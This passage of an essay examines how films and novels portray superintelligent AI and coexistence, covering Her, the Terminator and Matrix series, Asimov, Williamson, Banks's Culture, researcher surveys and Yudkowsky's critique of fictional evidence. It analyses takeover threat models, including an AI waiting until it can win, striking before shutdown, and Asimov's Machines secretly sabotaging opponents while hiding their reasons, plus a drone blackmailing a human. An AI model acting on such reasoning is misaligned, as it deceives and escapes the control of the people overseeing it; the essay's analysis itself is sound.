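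The outcome can also improve in sequels. *The Matrix Revolutions* (2003) ends with a truce, and in *The Matrix Resurrections* (2021) some machines live and work with free humans. Someone who codes only the first film would record a lasting human defeat, even though the four films together show something much closer to an unfinished peace process.

### *Her*

In *Her*, a lonely man named Theodore falls in love with Samantha, the AI in his new operating system. She starts by sorting his email. Near the end of the film, she tells him that she is talking to 8,316 others at the same time and is in love with 641 of them. She and the other operating systems have designed an upgrade that lets them think without matter, and soon afterwards they all leave.

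In *Her*, Samantha's self-improvement and her growing difficulty in explaining her thoughts to Theodore suggest that she has become superintelligent. This seems to happen within months, which would make it an intermediate takeoff. Nobody dies and no government falls. In *What 100 Years of Movies Say About the Probability of AI Doom*, Boyd describes the result as "a kind of existential demotion", in which people survive but discover that the machines prefer to do other things.

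The upgrade removes the usual reason for conflict. Machines that needed matter and energy might want the Earth, or at least a large share of the sun's output, as they do in *Accelerando*. Jonze avoids this problem in one line of dialogue and doesn't explain how a mind could run without either.

The operating systems leave at the end of *Her*, but their absence may not last. The company that sold Samantha presumably still has the original program and could install a new copy the next morning. That copy might grow in the same way, and a later version might decide to stay. The film ends on the night they leave, with Theodore and a friend sitting on a roof, before anyone could try this.

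### *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning*

In *The Final Reckoning*, an AI called the Entity has spread through the world's computer networks. It fakes information so well that governments no longer know what to believe, and it takes over one country's nuclear weapons after another. It intends to start a nuclear war and survive in a secure data vault in South Africa. The secret agent Ethan Hunt recovers the Entity's original source code from a sunken submarine and combines it with a virus a teammate wrote. This traps the Entity on a small storage drive in the vault, and a pickpocket named Grace pulls the drive out within a fraction of a second.

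The Entity is extremely good at predicting and manipulating people, but it probably doesn't count as superintelligent. A mind that greatly exceeded the best human strategists would probably not rely on a single refuge that its enemies could walk into. The film's plot depends on this weakness, because Hunt can't fight something that is everywhere.

Boyd considers this a common and comforting fantasy. He argues that people in films can destroy a robot, a server or a building, whereas real systems often have backups and copies in many places. This is mostly right, although few computers could run the largest AI models. People might be able to find the few data centers that could run a hostile model and switch them off, if they noticed in time and the owners agreed. Somebody could still restart the model from a stored backup. *The Final Reckoning* has the same problem, because Grace captures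 the Entity on a drive without destroying it, and Hunt has the drive when the film ends.

### How often people lose

Boyd's article on the website Fictionphile sorts 157 films by outcome. People avert the threat in 81 of them (52 percent), AI causes no human-ending catastrophe in 56 (36 percent), and 20 end in "full doom" (13 percent). People therefore avert the threat in about four out of five of the 101 films where AI poses one.

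The article's figures are inconsistent, possibly because parts of the text come from an earlier version. The article also says that the dataset contains 61 films and that about one in nine ends in full doom, although the table gives about one in eight. It defines a further category, "threat ongoing", but gives no count for it, and the other three categories already add up to 157. Boyd doesn't explain how he chose the films. His sample has a somewhat larger share of dangerous AI than Stat Significant's, in which AI is a villain about half the time, but the two use different definitions.

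The categories in the first table also combine different endings. "Full doom" includes extermination and subjection, so it covers *Colossus*, in which nearly everyone is still alive. "No doom" covers the AIs' departure in *Her* as well as films about harmless robots. "Threat averted" ranges from stopping a nuclear war to destroying one murderous doll in *M3GAN*. People usually beat the machine in the 81 films, but the table doesn't show how often they beat one that could have ended humanity.

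Peiro and colleagues used a more systematic method on a different question. They searched the film database IMDb for films about robots and AI, found 113, and collected 565 pages of plot synopses. A program called Alceste then split the text into short passages and grouped those that used similar words. It could classify 73 percent of them. The researchers interpreted and named the six groups:

| Group | Share of classified text | Some typical words | Some typical films |
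|---|---|---|---|
| Antagonist | 27% | shoot, gun, run | The *Terminator* series, *RoboCop* |
| Support | 22% | ship, battle, rebel | The *Star Wars* series |
| Relationship | 17% | human, artificial, creation | *Blade Runner*, *Ghost in the Shell* |
| Production | 14% | must, need, know | *Interstellar*, *Sunshine* |
| Rule | 12% | matrix, answer, phone | The *Matrix* series |
| Institution | 8% | computer, president, military | *Colossus*, *WarGames* |

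The percentages are shares of text, not of films, so a long series with detailed synopses can dominate a group. The group names also depend on the researchers' knowledge of the films. The words "ship" and "rebel" don't show that an AI is helping anyone, but people who have seen *Star Wars* know that its robots help people.

The synopsis study doesn't record how the films end, but its two largest groups, which make up about half of the classified text, are full of combat, whether the AI is an enemy or an ally. Peiro and colleagues also distinguish AI that appears as an individual from AI that appears as a system. Boyd similarly writes that a robot "is an enemy", whereas a system "is weather". This distinction matters for the outcome because a hero can shoot an individual.

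Portrayals of AI may have become more anxious in recent years. A content analysis published in January 2026 covered 11 films, the most popular from each year between 2014 and 2024 among 186 feature films that IMDb tags with "artificial intelligence". One researcher coded their themes. In the films up to 2019, AI was mostly a helper, like the robots in *Interstellar*. After 2020, manipulation, ethical problems and effects on society became more common.

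In the study's final grouping, one of the six films from 2014 to 2019 is critical or anxious about AI, compared with three of the five from 2020 to 2024. This is weak evidence of a trend. If the four anxious films were distributed at random among the eleven, the later period would have at least three of them about one time in five. Four of the six earlier films are about Marvel superheroes, three of whom have helpful AI assistants, so the change could reflect which series was popular. The study says that its sample is too small for firm conclusions about change over time.

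Anxious films don't necessarily end badly for humans, and none of these four ends with AI killing or ruling everyone. The heroes of *Avengers: Age of Ultron* destroy the hostile AI, and the machine in *Superintelligence* decides to spare humanity. The study's 2023 film, *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (which the study calls *The Final Reckoning*), ends with its AI, the Entity, still at large. In *Don't Look Up*, a comet kills nearly everyone.

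### Why a real war might be short

Skynet's war against humanity lasts from 1997 to 2029 in the first two *Terminator* films. By the end, Skynet can build a robot that passes for a person and send it through time, but it still hasn't found an effective way to kill people hiding in tunnels. Engineered diseases, for example, would probably work better than robots with guns.

The usual argument against such a long war is that a machine could choose when to fight. *AI can win a conflict against us*, an introductory text by the website AISafety.info, suggests that a weak AI might obey people, one of about equal power might trade with them, and a sufficiently capable one might try to take control. A machine that expects to grow stronger has little reason to start a fight it could lose. If it waits until it can win easily, the open conflict is short because people lose soon after they notice the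 attack. The conflict is also short if the machine badly overestimates itself, because people switch it off while it still depends on their power stations and data centers.

The same text argues that people can expect to lose even if they can't predict how, just as an ordinary chess player can expect to lose to the champion Magnus Carlsen. *AI can win a conflict against us* adds that this reasoning works only where there are many possible strategies to search through, and that the real world is easily complex enough. The chess comparison still favors the AI, because both players start with the same pieces. Carlsen would probably lose to a decent club player if he started with only a king and a few pawns. A new superintelligence with no robots or factories could be in a similar position, and would first have to get people to supply what it lacked.

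The speed of takeoff also affects how long the two sides stay evenly matched. Suppose a war is close only while neither side is more than twice as strong as the other, and human strength stays the same. The machine has to double its strength twice to go from half as strong as humanity to twice as strong. If each doubling takes a month, the war is close for two months. For a close war as long as Skynet's, each doubling would have to take 16 years. A long war is therefore much easier to believe in a story with a very soft takeoff than in one where the machine outgrows people in 25 days.

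This argument applies only to the open fighting. The preparation can take years, as it does in the race ending of *AI 2027*, where no war breaks out.

A machine might also attack before it was ready because its operators were about to shut it down, as Skynet's are, or replace it with a better one. Such a machine could be strong enough to survive but too weak to win, and the fighting might then drag on.

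A war could also last longer if there were humans on both sides. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* describes a global war between people who accept the rule of the AIs and people who reject it. A large part of humanity dies before the AI-backed side wins. This seems more plausible than a war of all humans against all machines, because the AIs would have human allies with armies, territory and factories. Rival AIs could also hold one another back for years. The argument for a short war is therefore strongest when one machine is far ahead of the others and can choose when to attack.

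### Why films prefer a war that people can win

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, asks when the reader last saw a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and nothing to replace it. He argues that such an event may be much more likely than heroes driving off an army of robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. As a result, people who have seen many stories about robot wars may come to think such wars more likely than they are, an error he calls "good-story bias."

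Mainstream films favor a war because, according to Boyd, they need rising danger, a crisis and a resolution, which a sudden extinction can't provide. A war gives the characters something to do. It also gives the machine a body, or at least a location, so the audience can see when it has lost. Boyd adds that films often show machines losing to love, sacrifice or improvisation, which flatters the audience by suggesting that people have something no calculation can match.

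A film's commercial success can then lead to sequels that continue the war. *Terminator 2* ends with the heroes seeming to have prevented the nuclear war, but *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003) reveals that they only delayed it. A studio that wants another film needs humans to survive and the threat to return. Peiro and colleagues point out a joke about this in *The Matrix Resurrections*, where a character announces that Warner Bros., the studio behind the real films, has decided to make a sequel to the trilogy.

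Suzy Shepherd's short film *Writing Doom* (2024) is about television writers whose bosses want a superintelligence as the villain of the next season. They try to treat it like any other villain, but gradually realize that their characters could not believably beat it. Shepherd avoids this problem by filming the writers' argument instead of the war.

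## Whether fiction makes coexistence plausible

A story about superintelligence can also end with neither side beating the other. Writers have imagined at least four forms of coexistence:

| Form | Who makes the large decisions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership | People and machines together | The Culture in Iain M. Banks's novels, as its admirers see it |
| Guardianship | Machines, for people's benefit | Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" |
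| Toleration | Machines, which take little interest in people | Most of the godlike Powers in *A Fire Upon the Deep* |
| Living apart | Each side for itself | *Her*, after the operating systems leave |

Each form of coexistence can break down. Partners may stop needing each other, guardians may start to imprison the people they protect, machines that tolerate people may start to want what people have, and machines that left may come back.

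### What a story has to explain

Many writers make the machines kind and leave it there. One way to tell an explanation from an assumption is to ask what would bring the arrangement to an end. Samuel Butler's complacent Erewhonians could have answered this, since they expected good treatment for as long as machines needed people in order to reproduce. Their explanation may be wrong, but it is an explanation. A convincing story of coexistence has to answer four questions:

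1. Why do the machines value humans?
2. Why do they still value humans after improving themselves many times?
3. Why doesn't competition for matter, energy and space push humans out?
4. Why are human lives still worth living when machines do everything better?

Preserving a machine's concern for people through repeated redesigns is harder than it looks. If each redesign has a 99 percent chance of preserving that concern, the chance that it survives the 49 generations in Chalmers's example is only about 61 percent. Machines that check their successors or correct one another could do much better, but the writer has to include some such safeguard. Most novels begin long after somebody has solved this problem, while in *AI 2040* people spend a decade on it before they allow superintelligence.

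Machines competing for resources could take the rest of the solar system and lose very little by leaving Earth alone, since it has about 0.2 percent of the mass of the sun's planets and receives less than a billionth of the sun's light. But they would still have to care enough to give up that little, and so would every rival with the power to take it. In Stross's own reading of *Accelerando*, the people who seem to end up safe around dim stars are simulations.

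### "The Evitable Conflict"

Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the last story in *I, Robot*, is set in 2052. Four giant computers called the Machines plan the world's economy, and war and poverty have largely disappeared. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, worries because the Machines seem to be making small mistakes. A steel company has produced too much, a canal in Mexico is behind schedule, and a plant in China has laid off workers. Byerley suspects sabotage by the Society for Humanity, a group that opposes the Machines.

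The robot psychologist Susan Calvin works out that the Machines are making the mistakes deliberately. Each mistake reduces the influence of someone who opposes them. The Machines follow the First Law of Robotics, the rule against harm that makes Prime Intellect save a dying woman, but they have extended it from individual people to humanity as a whole. They protect themselves, as gently as they can, because humanity would suffer without them. They keep this secret because knowing it would hurt people's pride.

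The First Law explains why Asimov's Machines value humans. Mathematicians developed the Machines over ten rounds, each time using one artificial brain to calculate a better one, until nobody could check the result. The First Law survives all ten rounds, but its meaning changes. A rule that once protected every individual now allows a Machine to damage a manager's career for the general good. This harm is mild, but the same reasoning could justify far worse. Calvin can only guess at what the Machines are doing from their apparent errors.

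In 1993, Vinge raised a different objection to building rules into a superhuman mind. He thought any rules strict enough to work would make the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition between people would favor the more dangerous model. Asimov's story avoids this problem because nobody in it builds a rival machine.

The strength of Vinge's objection depends on how much the rules slow a machine's growth. If looking after people slows it by 1 percent, the restricted machine will have doubled in size 99 times by the time an unrestricted rival has doubled 100 times, and will be half as large. A hundred doublings would turn a ton of machinery into something more than 600 times as massive as the sun, so both machines would run into other limits long before then. If the rules halve the growth rate, the rival will be about a thousand times as large as the restricted machine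 after only twenty doublings. Asimov doesn't say how much the rules slow his Machines.

Byerley finds Calvin's conclusion horrible, but Calvin may find it wonderful. She tells him that humankind never really controlled its own future, because it was always at the mercy of economic and social forces it didn't understand. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the Machines took that control away. But people could at least argue about those forces, vote on what to do and find out later that they had been wrong, which they can't do with a planner that hides its reasons. Asimov gives people comfortable lives under guardianship, and whether those lives are good depends on how much their ignorance matters.

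### "With Folded Hands"

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" could be a reply to Asimov's story, though it came out three years earlier, in 1947. Underhill sells household robots in a small town until a new company arrives with much better ones, the humanoids. They follow a Prime Directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm." They soon do all the work, then forbid people to drive or use tools that could hurt them. Underhill's daughter gives up the violin because she will never play as well as a humanoid. The humanoids operate on the brains of people who stay unhappy.

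Underhill's lodger, Sledge, is the inventor of the humanoids. Weapons based on one of his discoveries had destroyed his home planet, and he built the humanoids to stop people from ever doing this again. A central brain on that planet controls them all, and Sledge designed it so that nobody could change it. He and Underhill try to destroy it and fail. The humanoids operate on Sledge, who wakes up cheerful and remembers none of it.

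Williamson answers the first three questions better than Asimov does. The humanoids value people because Sledge made them that way. No one can alter the brain, so their values can't drift, and no rival can compete with them. The arrangement could last forever. It fails only because the lives it protects are hardly worth living, and for the same reason it doesn't qualify as coexistence.

The story shows that the second question needs a condition. A machine's lasting concern for people is good only if that concern was worded correctly at the start. "Obey" and "guard" conflict whenever a person wants to do something risky, and the humanoids always choose "guard". Sledge can see the mistake, but he can't fix it because he removed every means of correcting it.

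The operation also destroys the evidence of unhappiness. If the humanoids counted happy people, they would find a great many, but reports of contentment are meaningful only where people are free to be discontented. By the end, even Underhill insists that he is happy, because he has seen what the humanoids do to people who aren't.

### Banks's reasons for keeping humans

The most detailed attempt at a happy coexistence is the Culture, an interstellar civilization in a series of novels by Iain M. Banks that began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987. Its citizens have no money, no laws and no need to work. Clearly superintelligent AIs called Minds run its spaceships and artificial worlds. *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994) explains how the society works.

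Banks considered it entirely possible that real AIs would refuse to have anything to do with people. But he thought their designers might be able to influence this, and that the AIs would then quite possibly agree to further the aims of the civilization that made them. Other AIs design the Culture's AIs to want to live, to experience things and understand them, and to enjoy their own thinking, but Banks does not list concern for humans among these traits.

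People benefit from these desires indirectly. A machine could fill the universe with copies of itself, but Banks asked "where is the fun in that?" A mind that enjoys learning would find a uniform universe unbearably dull, so it has a reason to preserve variety, including people. That doesn't give it a reason to be kind to them. A biologist may be fascinated by fruit flies and still breed them with deformed wings. Curiosity also doesn't require thirty trillion people, the population Banks gives.

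Banks's history of the Culture does more to explain why its AIs are kind to people. The Culture began about nine thousand years before the stories, when ships and space habitats broke away from the states and companies that owned them. Life in space was dangerous and the ships and habitats depended on one another, so people and AIs cooperated to survive. By the time survival was easy, their shared aims had become moral ones. The conscious machines have no grievance, because drudgery goes to machines too simple to be conscious. This is a plausible way for a partnership to start. It is less clear that the partnership would last for thousands of years after the need for it had gone, and Butler's Erewhonians would have doubted it.

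Banks answers the question about resources by giving the Culture far more matter than it needs. Most of its people live on Orbitals, rings about ten million kilometers around that spin to imitate gravity. The matter in one planet like Earth would make 1,500 Orbitals, each holding up to 50 billion people, or 75 trillion in all. The Culture's entire population would need only about 40 percent of that matter, and the galaxy has billions of planets. The Minds don't want the matter for computing either, since they work largely in hyperspace, and starships run on an "Energy Grid" between universes. Banks cheerfully admitted that this physics was fake. Like the Zones in Vinge's novels, it removes a problem that the plot couldn't otherwise solve.

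Banks deals with self-improvement mainly by having it slow down. In a 2010 interview with Jude Roberts, who was writing a doctoral thesis on the Culture, he explained that the novels all take place in a stable period of mature technology, thousands of years after the Culture began. New Minds still appear, and the small number that turn out badly can accept a redesign, a more limited role or a supervised exile. Unlike Sledge, the Culture lets values vary and relies on the majority to correct the exceptions. But nobody would correct the majority if most of the Minds changed in the same direction.

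According to Banks, people's lives in the Culture stay worth living because they can do nearly anything they like and still feel of some use. He also gave the Culture two ways to notice if this stopped being true. People can change sex over about a year, so if one sex had a better life, more and more people would choose it and the imbalance would be obvious. They can also produce drugs in their own glands at will. If most of them spent their lives intoxicated, everyone would know that something was badly wrong with reality. Both signs are much better measures than a humanoid's count of smiling faces, provided that the Minds haven't changed what people want.

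### Whether the humans are pets

The strongest line for Banks's critics is his own remark that humans "have a status somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites." He was describing life on starships, which don't need a crew, and he included drones, the Culture's AIs of roughly human intelligence. Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, quote the phrase without the words about running starships, so it seems to describe human life in general. But Minds also run the Orbitals, so the description may fit most people anyway.

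Boris the Brave (2025), in *The Culture Novels as a Dystopia*, makes the fullest case that it does. The blog post deliberately reads the novels against their apparent meaning, and trusts claims about the Culture only where events confirm them. It argues that:

- The citizens are suspiciously alike. Even Gurgeh, the misfit hero of *The Player of Games*, shares nearly all the Culture's values, and people like him are common on Earth today.
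- Anyone could use the Culture's technology to raise an army of like-minded clones, but nobody does. The Minds must be preventing it, probably by having altered people's genes.
- Intelligence doesn't explain why the Minds are kind, because the novels include other superintelligences that aren't.
- Minds that go rogue are destroyed by the others, so the Culture rests on force and on the values its founding Minds happened to have.

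Some of the Minds in Banks's novels are unkind. If his reasons for coexistence applied to any sufficiently intelligent mind, these Minds shouldn't exist. The kindness of the others must come from their design or their history, and with a different design or history they would have turned out differently.

The argument about clones is weaker, because Banks described much of this control openly. The Culture diverts most of its megalomaniacs into elaborate games. If someone takes a ship and tries to become the god of a backward planet, Contact, the section that deals with other civilizations, follows them. A murderer is followed for life by a drone that prevents them from killing again. These are limits on what people may do to others, and most human societies have harsher ones. The suspicion about genes is harder to dismiss. Almost everyone in the Culture carries genetic alterations, and Banks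 told Roberts that real humans would probably need to change their genes before they could build even a modest utopia. If the Minds had bred people to be content, that contentment would prove as little as Sledge's.

There are several replies to the charge that humans are pets. A commenter on the blog post cites *Look to Windward*, in which two groups argue for centuries about a huge system of cable cars, as evidence that the citizens are not so uniform. People can also leave, which pets usually can't. Before the Culture's war with the Idirans, its ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight, and the minority broke away as a neutral faction. Many of its members never came back. However, individuals who renounce the Culture lose its technology, and Contact supervises where they settle.

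People also vote on public questions, with one vote each. But a Hub, the AI at the center of an Orbital, usually carries out the result, and Banks wrote that even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when passengers suggest a detour to see a supernova. Human votes count because the Minds choose to respect them, which makes the arrangement a polite guardianship rather than a partnership. Many people would happily accept it, and it may be a better life than anyone has now, but it gives them no protection if the Minds decide to treat them differently.

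### *The Player of Games*

*The Player of Games* (1988) somewhat complicates this relationship. Gurgeh, one of the Culture's best game players, is bored. Contact invites him to visit the Empire of Azad, a cruel state that chooses its emperor through a very complicated game. He hesitates until a drone helps him cheat in a match at home and then threatens to expose him. He travels to the empire, plays far better than anyone there expected and finally outplays the emperor, who tries to kill him but dies when a drone deflects the shot. The empire collapses. Readers then learn that this was the same drone that had blackmailed Gurgeh, and that the Minds had planned for the empire to fall.

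Gurgeh is hardly a useless pet, since what he does matters to billions of people, but he isn't much of a partner either, because nobody told him what he was doing. Boris the Brave argues that the Minds don't need agents like him, since they could build artificial bodies that would do the job better. That is probably true here, although a human champion may have humiliated the empire more than a disguised machine could. If so, the Minds may have sent Gurgeh partly for his own benefit, as the mission does end his boredom.

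Banks took this problem seriously. He told Roberts that the one desire the Culture can't satisfy from within itself is "the urge not to feel useless", and so it helps other civilizations. At its worst, he said, this help resembles the lady of the manor taking bread to the villagers, though the Culture didn't cause their poverty. Most citizens never do this work and have to feel useful through those who do. They can paint or compose, but only as amateurs, because they know almost any Mind could do it better.

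The novels therefore depend on there being less fortunate people somewhere else. A civilization that had already helped everyone, or that was alone in the galaxy, would have to find some other purpose. Banks leaves open what that purpose would be, which is awkward for anyone who wants to use the Culture as a model for a future with no aliens to rescue.

### Vinge's best case

In his 1993 essay, Vinge also described the best outcome he could ask for. Humans would become their own successors by using technology to enlarge their minds. Remembering where they came from would soften any injustice to those who stayed behind. Unaltered people would be treated well, and might even appear to be "masters of godlike slaves". Everyone could live as long as the universe lasted.

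This partly answers the first question, because minds that used to be human already have a reason to care about humans, while machines built from scratch need one. Vinge then cast doubt on this answer himself. He argued that a mind that stays the same size can't live forever, because after a few thousand years it would look more like a repeating loop of tape than a person. It would have to keep growing. The later mind would contain everything the earlier one was, and vastly more, so Vinge asked what fellow feeling it could have for the person it used to be.

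Childhood is a helpful comparison, up to a point. Adults have outgrown nearly everything they cared about at four, and most of them are still kind to four-year-olds. But adults live among children, depend on the next generation and have evolved instincts to care for it. A mind a million times larger than a human one might have none of these reasons for kindness, and remembering what it was like to be human wouldn't necessarily make it sympathetic.

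Vinge also expected the idea of a single lasting person to break down. Superhuman minds could probably copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit the problem. It might then be unclear whether the successor is the same person. He concluded that the new era was too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil", though he hoped that much of what people value, such as knowledge and memory, would survive.

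Banks avoids this difficulty by letting people die. Humans in the Culture normally live for 350 to 400 years, well short of the point at which Vinge's tape would begin to repeat, and consider it bad manners to pretend that death is unnatural. They can choose to live longer or transfer their personalities to machines, but most don't. The stories are also set in an age when enlarging the human mind is out of fashion. The Culture's people remain recognizably human because they have mostly declined Vinge's best case. This makes them much easier to write about but leaves them permanently dependent on minds that were never human.

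### The Culture as a model for AI companies

The Culture has become the standard picture of a good future with AI. In March 2025, the blog Educating Silicon called it by far the most common answer to what such a future would look like, and fairly summarized it as one where AIs make the big decisions, humanity is in some ways disempowered, and life is still pretty great. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already called it "the best picture of a post-AGI future", as quoted by Boucher and McAvan.

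Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that Gurgeh's victory in *The Player of Games* shows the Culture's values to be "a winning strategy", even in a game designed by a ruthless society. He thinks simple intuitions about fairness, cooperation and autonomy add up over time and lead towards democracy and the rule of law, and that AI could help humanity get there sooner.

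The novel is weaker evidence for this than Amodei suggests. Gurgeh wins by playing in the Culture's style, but he plays because he was blackmailed and survives because of a hidden drone. The emperor faced a society that was vastly more powerful than his own as well as more decent. A fairer test would be a contest between a kind superintelligence and a cruel one of equal strength, which the novel doesn't depict. Amodei also hopes for something different from the Culture, because he wants people to govern themselves, whereas Minds run the Culture.

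Amodei is more persuasive on whether life would still have meaning. He points out that most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't seem much bothered by it. He enjoys swimming and video games although other people are far better at them, and he expects meaning to come mostly from relationships. Some people do mind, like Underhill's daughter, who gives up the violin, but the humanoids had also taken away nearly everything else she might have done. Chess players, at least, have kept playing in the decades since computers began to beat the world champion.

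Amodei finds the economic question harder. He expects people to stay useful for a while, even after AI can do most of their work, but thinks AI will eventually become so cheap and capable that the present economy stops making sense. One possibility he mentions is an economy of AI systems that give resources to humans based on what the AIs think it makes sense to reward, using judgments derived from human values. This would make the AIs guardians, and it's unclear what would happen if their judgments drifted. Amodei doesn't endorse this arrangement and says every option has many possible problems.

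Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has been the most open about Banks's influence on him. In 2024 he told an audience at the VivaTech conference that AI would probably bring Banks's "space socialism", according to Language Log's *The future of AI*. *Elon’s Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong* (Ferguson, 2026) reports that Musk again credited the novels in a July 2026 interview with *The Economist*. He predicted that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, that robots would provide more than anyone could consume, and that work would become optional, like growing your own vegetables.

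Musk used to describe much the same future as a danger. Vice's *why are elon musk and mark zuckerberg reading utopian sci fi* quotes his older remark that people would be "like a pet labrador if we're lucky", and suggests that he was afraid of humanity turning into the Culture. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a well-kept pet also has plenty of food, no work and an owner who loves it.

Ferguson, a historian, thinks that Banks's novels rest on unlikely assumptions, including limitless abundance and AIs whose priorities match those of many humanoid species. AI and robots that do most work cheaply could produce great abundance, even if it has limits, but there is no comparable reason to expect that the machines would want to share it. Banks makes the Minds kind from the start, and the abundance is good for people only because of that.

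Boucher and McAvan object that technology executives treat Banks's series as a blueprint, when it is ambivalent and often ironic. In their view, the series offers an attractive language for rule by superintelligence, which makes the loss of democratic control easier to overlook and the harm done along the way easier to excuse. They concede that fiction doesn't strictly determine what anyone does. It is also hard to tell whether the novels have changed any company's decisions or only given its leaders an appealing way to describe them.

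Banks would probably have objected to some of his current admirers. He told Roberts that he pretty much despised American libertarianism, and asked which bit of the Culture having no money or private property libertarians had missed. Carroll's *Elon Musk Just Doesn't Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks* makes a similar complaint about Musk, who in 2018 called himself a utopian anarchist of the kind Banks described. Raven's *cultural critique commencing* offers a more generous explanation for why socialists and billionaires both like the Culture. Raven follows Alan Jacobs, who argued in *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, published in The New Atlantis, that the Culture is a liberal utopia, and suspects that both groups are closer to the liberal center than they would like to think.

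The political argument matters for coexistence because Banks's novels contain very little about who owns the first Minds. The Culture's founders broke away from states and companies, and their AIs came with them. Banks called this the most vulnerable point in the Culture's history and the easiest place to argue that things would have turned out differently. If an AI company built the first superintelligence today, that superintelligence would belong to the kind of institution the Culture's founders escaped.

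### What researchers expect

AI researchers are more hopeful than most films, but many also take the worst outcomes seriously. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers, about 68 percent thought good long-run outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Among the pessimists, 59 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely good one. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent.

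Müller and Bostrom's respondents had been gloomier a decade earlier. On average, they gave a 52 percent chance of a good or extremely good outcome and a 31 percent chance of a bad or extremely bad one, including 18 percent for an existential catastrophe. The most-cited researchers among them gave good outcomes 60 percent and bad ones 21 percent. The two surveys reached different people, so the difference doesn't show that anyone became more optimistic.

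Neither survey measures the chance of coexistence with a superintelligence. High-level machine intelligence needn't be superintelligent, and a respondent who expected a good outcome could have been imagining the Culture, or a world where people stay in charge and have much better medicine. Respondents didn't have to say why the machines would treat people well, so their optimism doesn't supply the explanation that most of the novelists left out.

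## What fiction can show about the real future

When Eliezer Yudkowsky brought up advanced AI in the 2000s, more than half the time people first mentioned the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he argued that this was a mistake in reasoning and that people shouldn't even use a story as the starting point for discussing the future.

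### Stories as evidence

Writers choose a story's events for their interest, so a story isn't a sample of what could happen. Bostrom's good-story bias is one result. Yudkowsky thought that correcting for such biases still wouldn't be enough, because a novelist has to pick one outcome and can't express uncertainty by dividing probability among several, as a forecaster can. In his parody of a story that tries to do so, a hero boards an alien spacecraft armed with a titanium sword with 30 percent probability, a crowbar with 20 percent and a black discus with 45 percent.

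He also objected to asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix*, even when the answer is no. Suppose there are about a million (2²⁰) equally likely futures, and each bit of evidence halves the number remaining. Narrowing them to four takes 18 bits and picking the right one takes only two more, so nearly all the evidence is needed to find the four candidates. People who start from a film have singled out one future without that evidence, and they can argue about it at length without considering any others.

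Few viewers literally believe what they see. Yudkowsky pointed out that people who had watched the *Terminator* films didn't hide in fallout shelters on August 29, 1997. But they do cite the nuclear war that smart AI causes in *The Terminator* as if it had really happened on another planet much like Earth.

Someone once suggested to Yudkowsky that Vinge didn't expect brain-computer interfaces to increase intelligence much, citing Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveler in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime*. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware, then realized that he was defending a fictional character's abilities as if he were real. He could properly say only that Vinge had chosen to write the character that way, for reasons that might or might not include what Vinge expected to happen.

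This seems right as far as probabilities go. Averaging the arrival dates in a hundred novels wouldn't produce a forecast, however careful each novelist was.

### What a story can establish

A single invented case can refute a general claim. In "With Folded Hands", machines always obey a rule to guard people from harm, and they make everyone's life miserable. The story is a counterexample to the claim that a machine is safe as long as it obeys such a rule. The machines don't need to be real, because the claim is about what would follow from the rule. The story therefore gives a reason to word the rule differently, though no reason to expect that anyone will build such machines.

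Stories can also draw attention to a hidden assumption. In Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, Ana spends years raising Jax, an AI. Most arguments for fast growth assume that nobody has to raise an AI. The novella can't show whether that assumption is true, because that depends on how machine learning works.

*Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024), an article in the SFRA Review, similarly argues that science fiction helps public debate by letting people reason about frightening scenarios, so they can dismiss unfounded fears and consider fears that at first seem far-fetched. The article acknowledges that stories of an AI apocalypse may also damage confidence in useful applications. Its argument holds only if people think about the scenarios as well as being frightened by them.

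A fiction writer can also make almost anything happen by changing the physics, as Williams and Banks do, so readers have to check whether the interesting part of the story depends on that change.

### *Untold AI*

If stories help people notice possibilities, it matters which ones they leave out. Christopher Noessel, a designer who then worked at IBM, tried to find out in Sci-fi Interfaces' *Untold AI* (2018), a series of blog posts. His method had four main steps:

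1. He listed films and television shows about AI, starting with a workshop of eight people in Norway and adding titles from Wikipedia and IMDb. The list grew to 120.
2. He asked what an audience would conclude from each story about AI in the real world. This produced 35 lessons, such as "AI will seek to subjugate us".
3. He collected manifestos from groups that think about the future of AI, and condensed them into a list of demands.
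4. He matched the lessons with the demands and looked at what was left over.

When he published the results, 22 of the demands matched something on screen and 27 didn't. He sorted them into five groups:

| Aim | Some demands found on screen | Some demands missing |
|---|---|---|
| Build the right AI | Keep it controllable; align its goals with ours | Make it explain its decisions; let people appeal to a human |
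| Build it in the right way | Study human and AI psychology | Fund research; consult a wider range of people |
| Manage the risks | Prevent any one group from monopolizing intelligence | Manage upheaval in the labor market; share the benefits fairly |
| Monitor AI | Watch for malicious AI | Find measures that show when AI is becoming dangerous |
| Describe AI accurately | None | Avoid hype; teach legislators about AI |

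Noessel then added Google's AI principles and a manifesto he had helped write. The poster Sci-fi Interfaces published that summer showed 29 missing demands.

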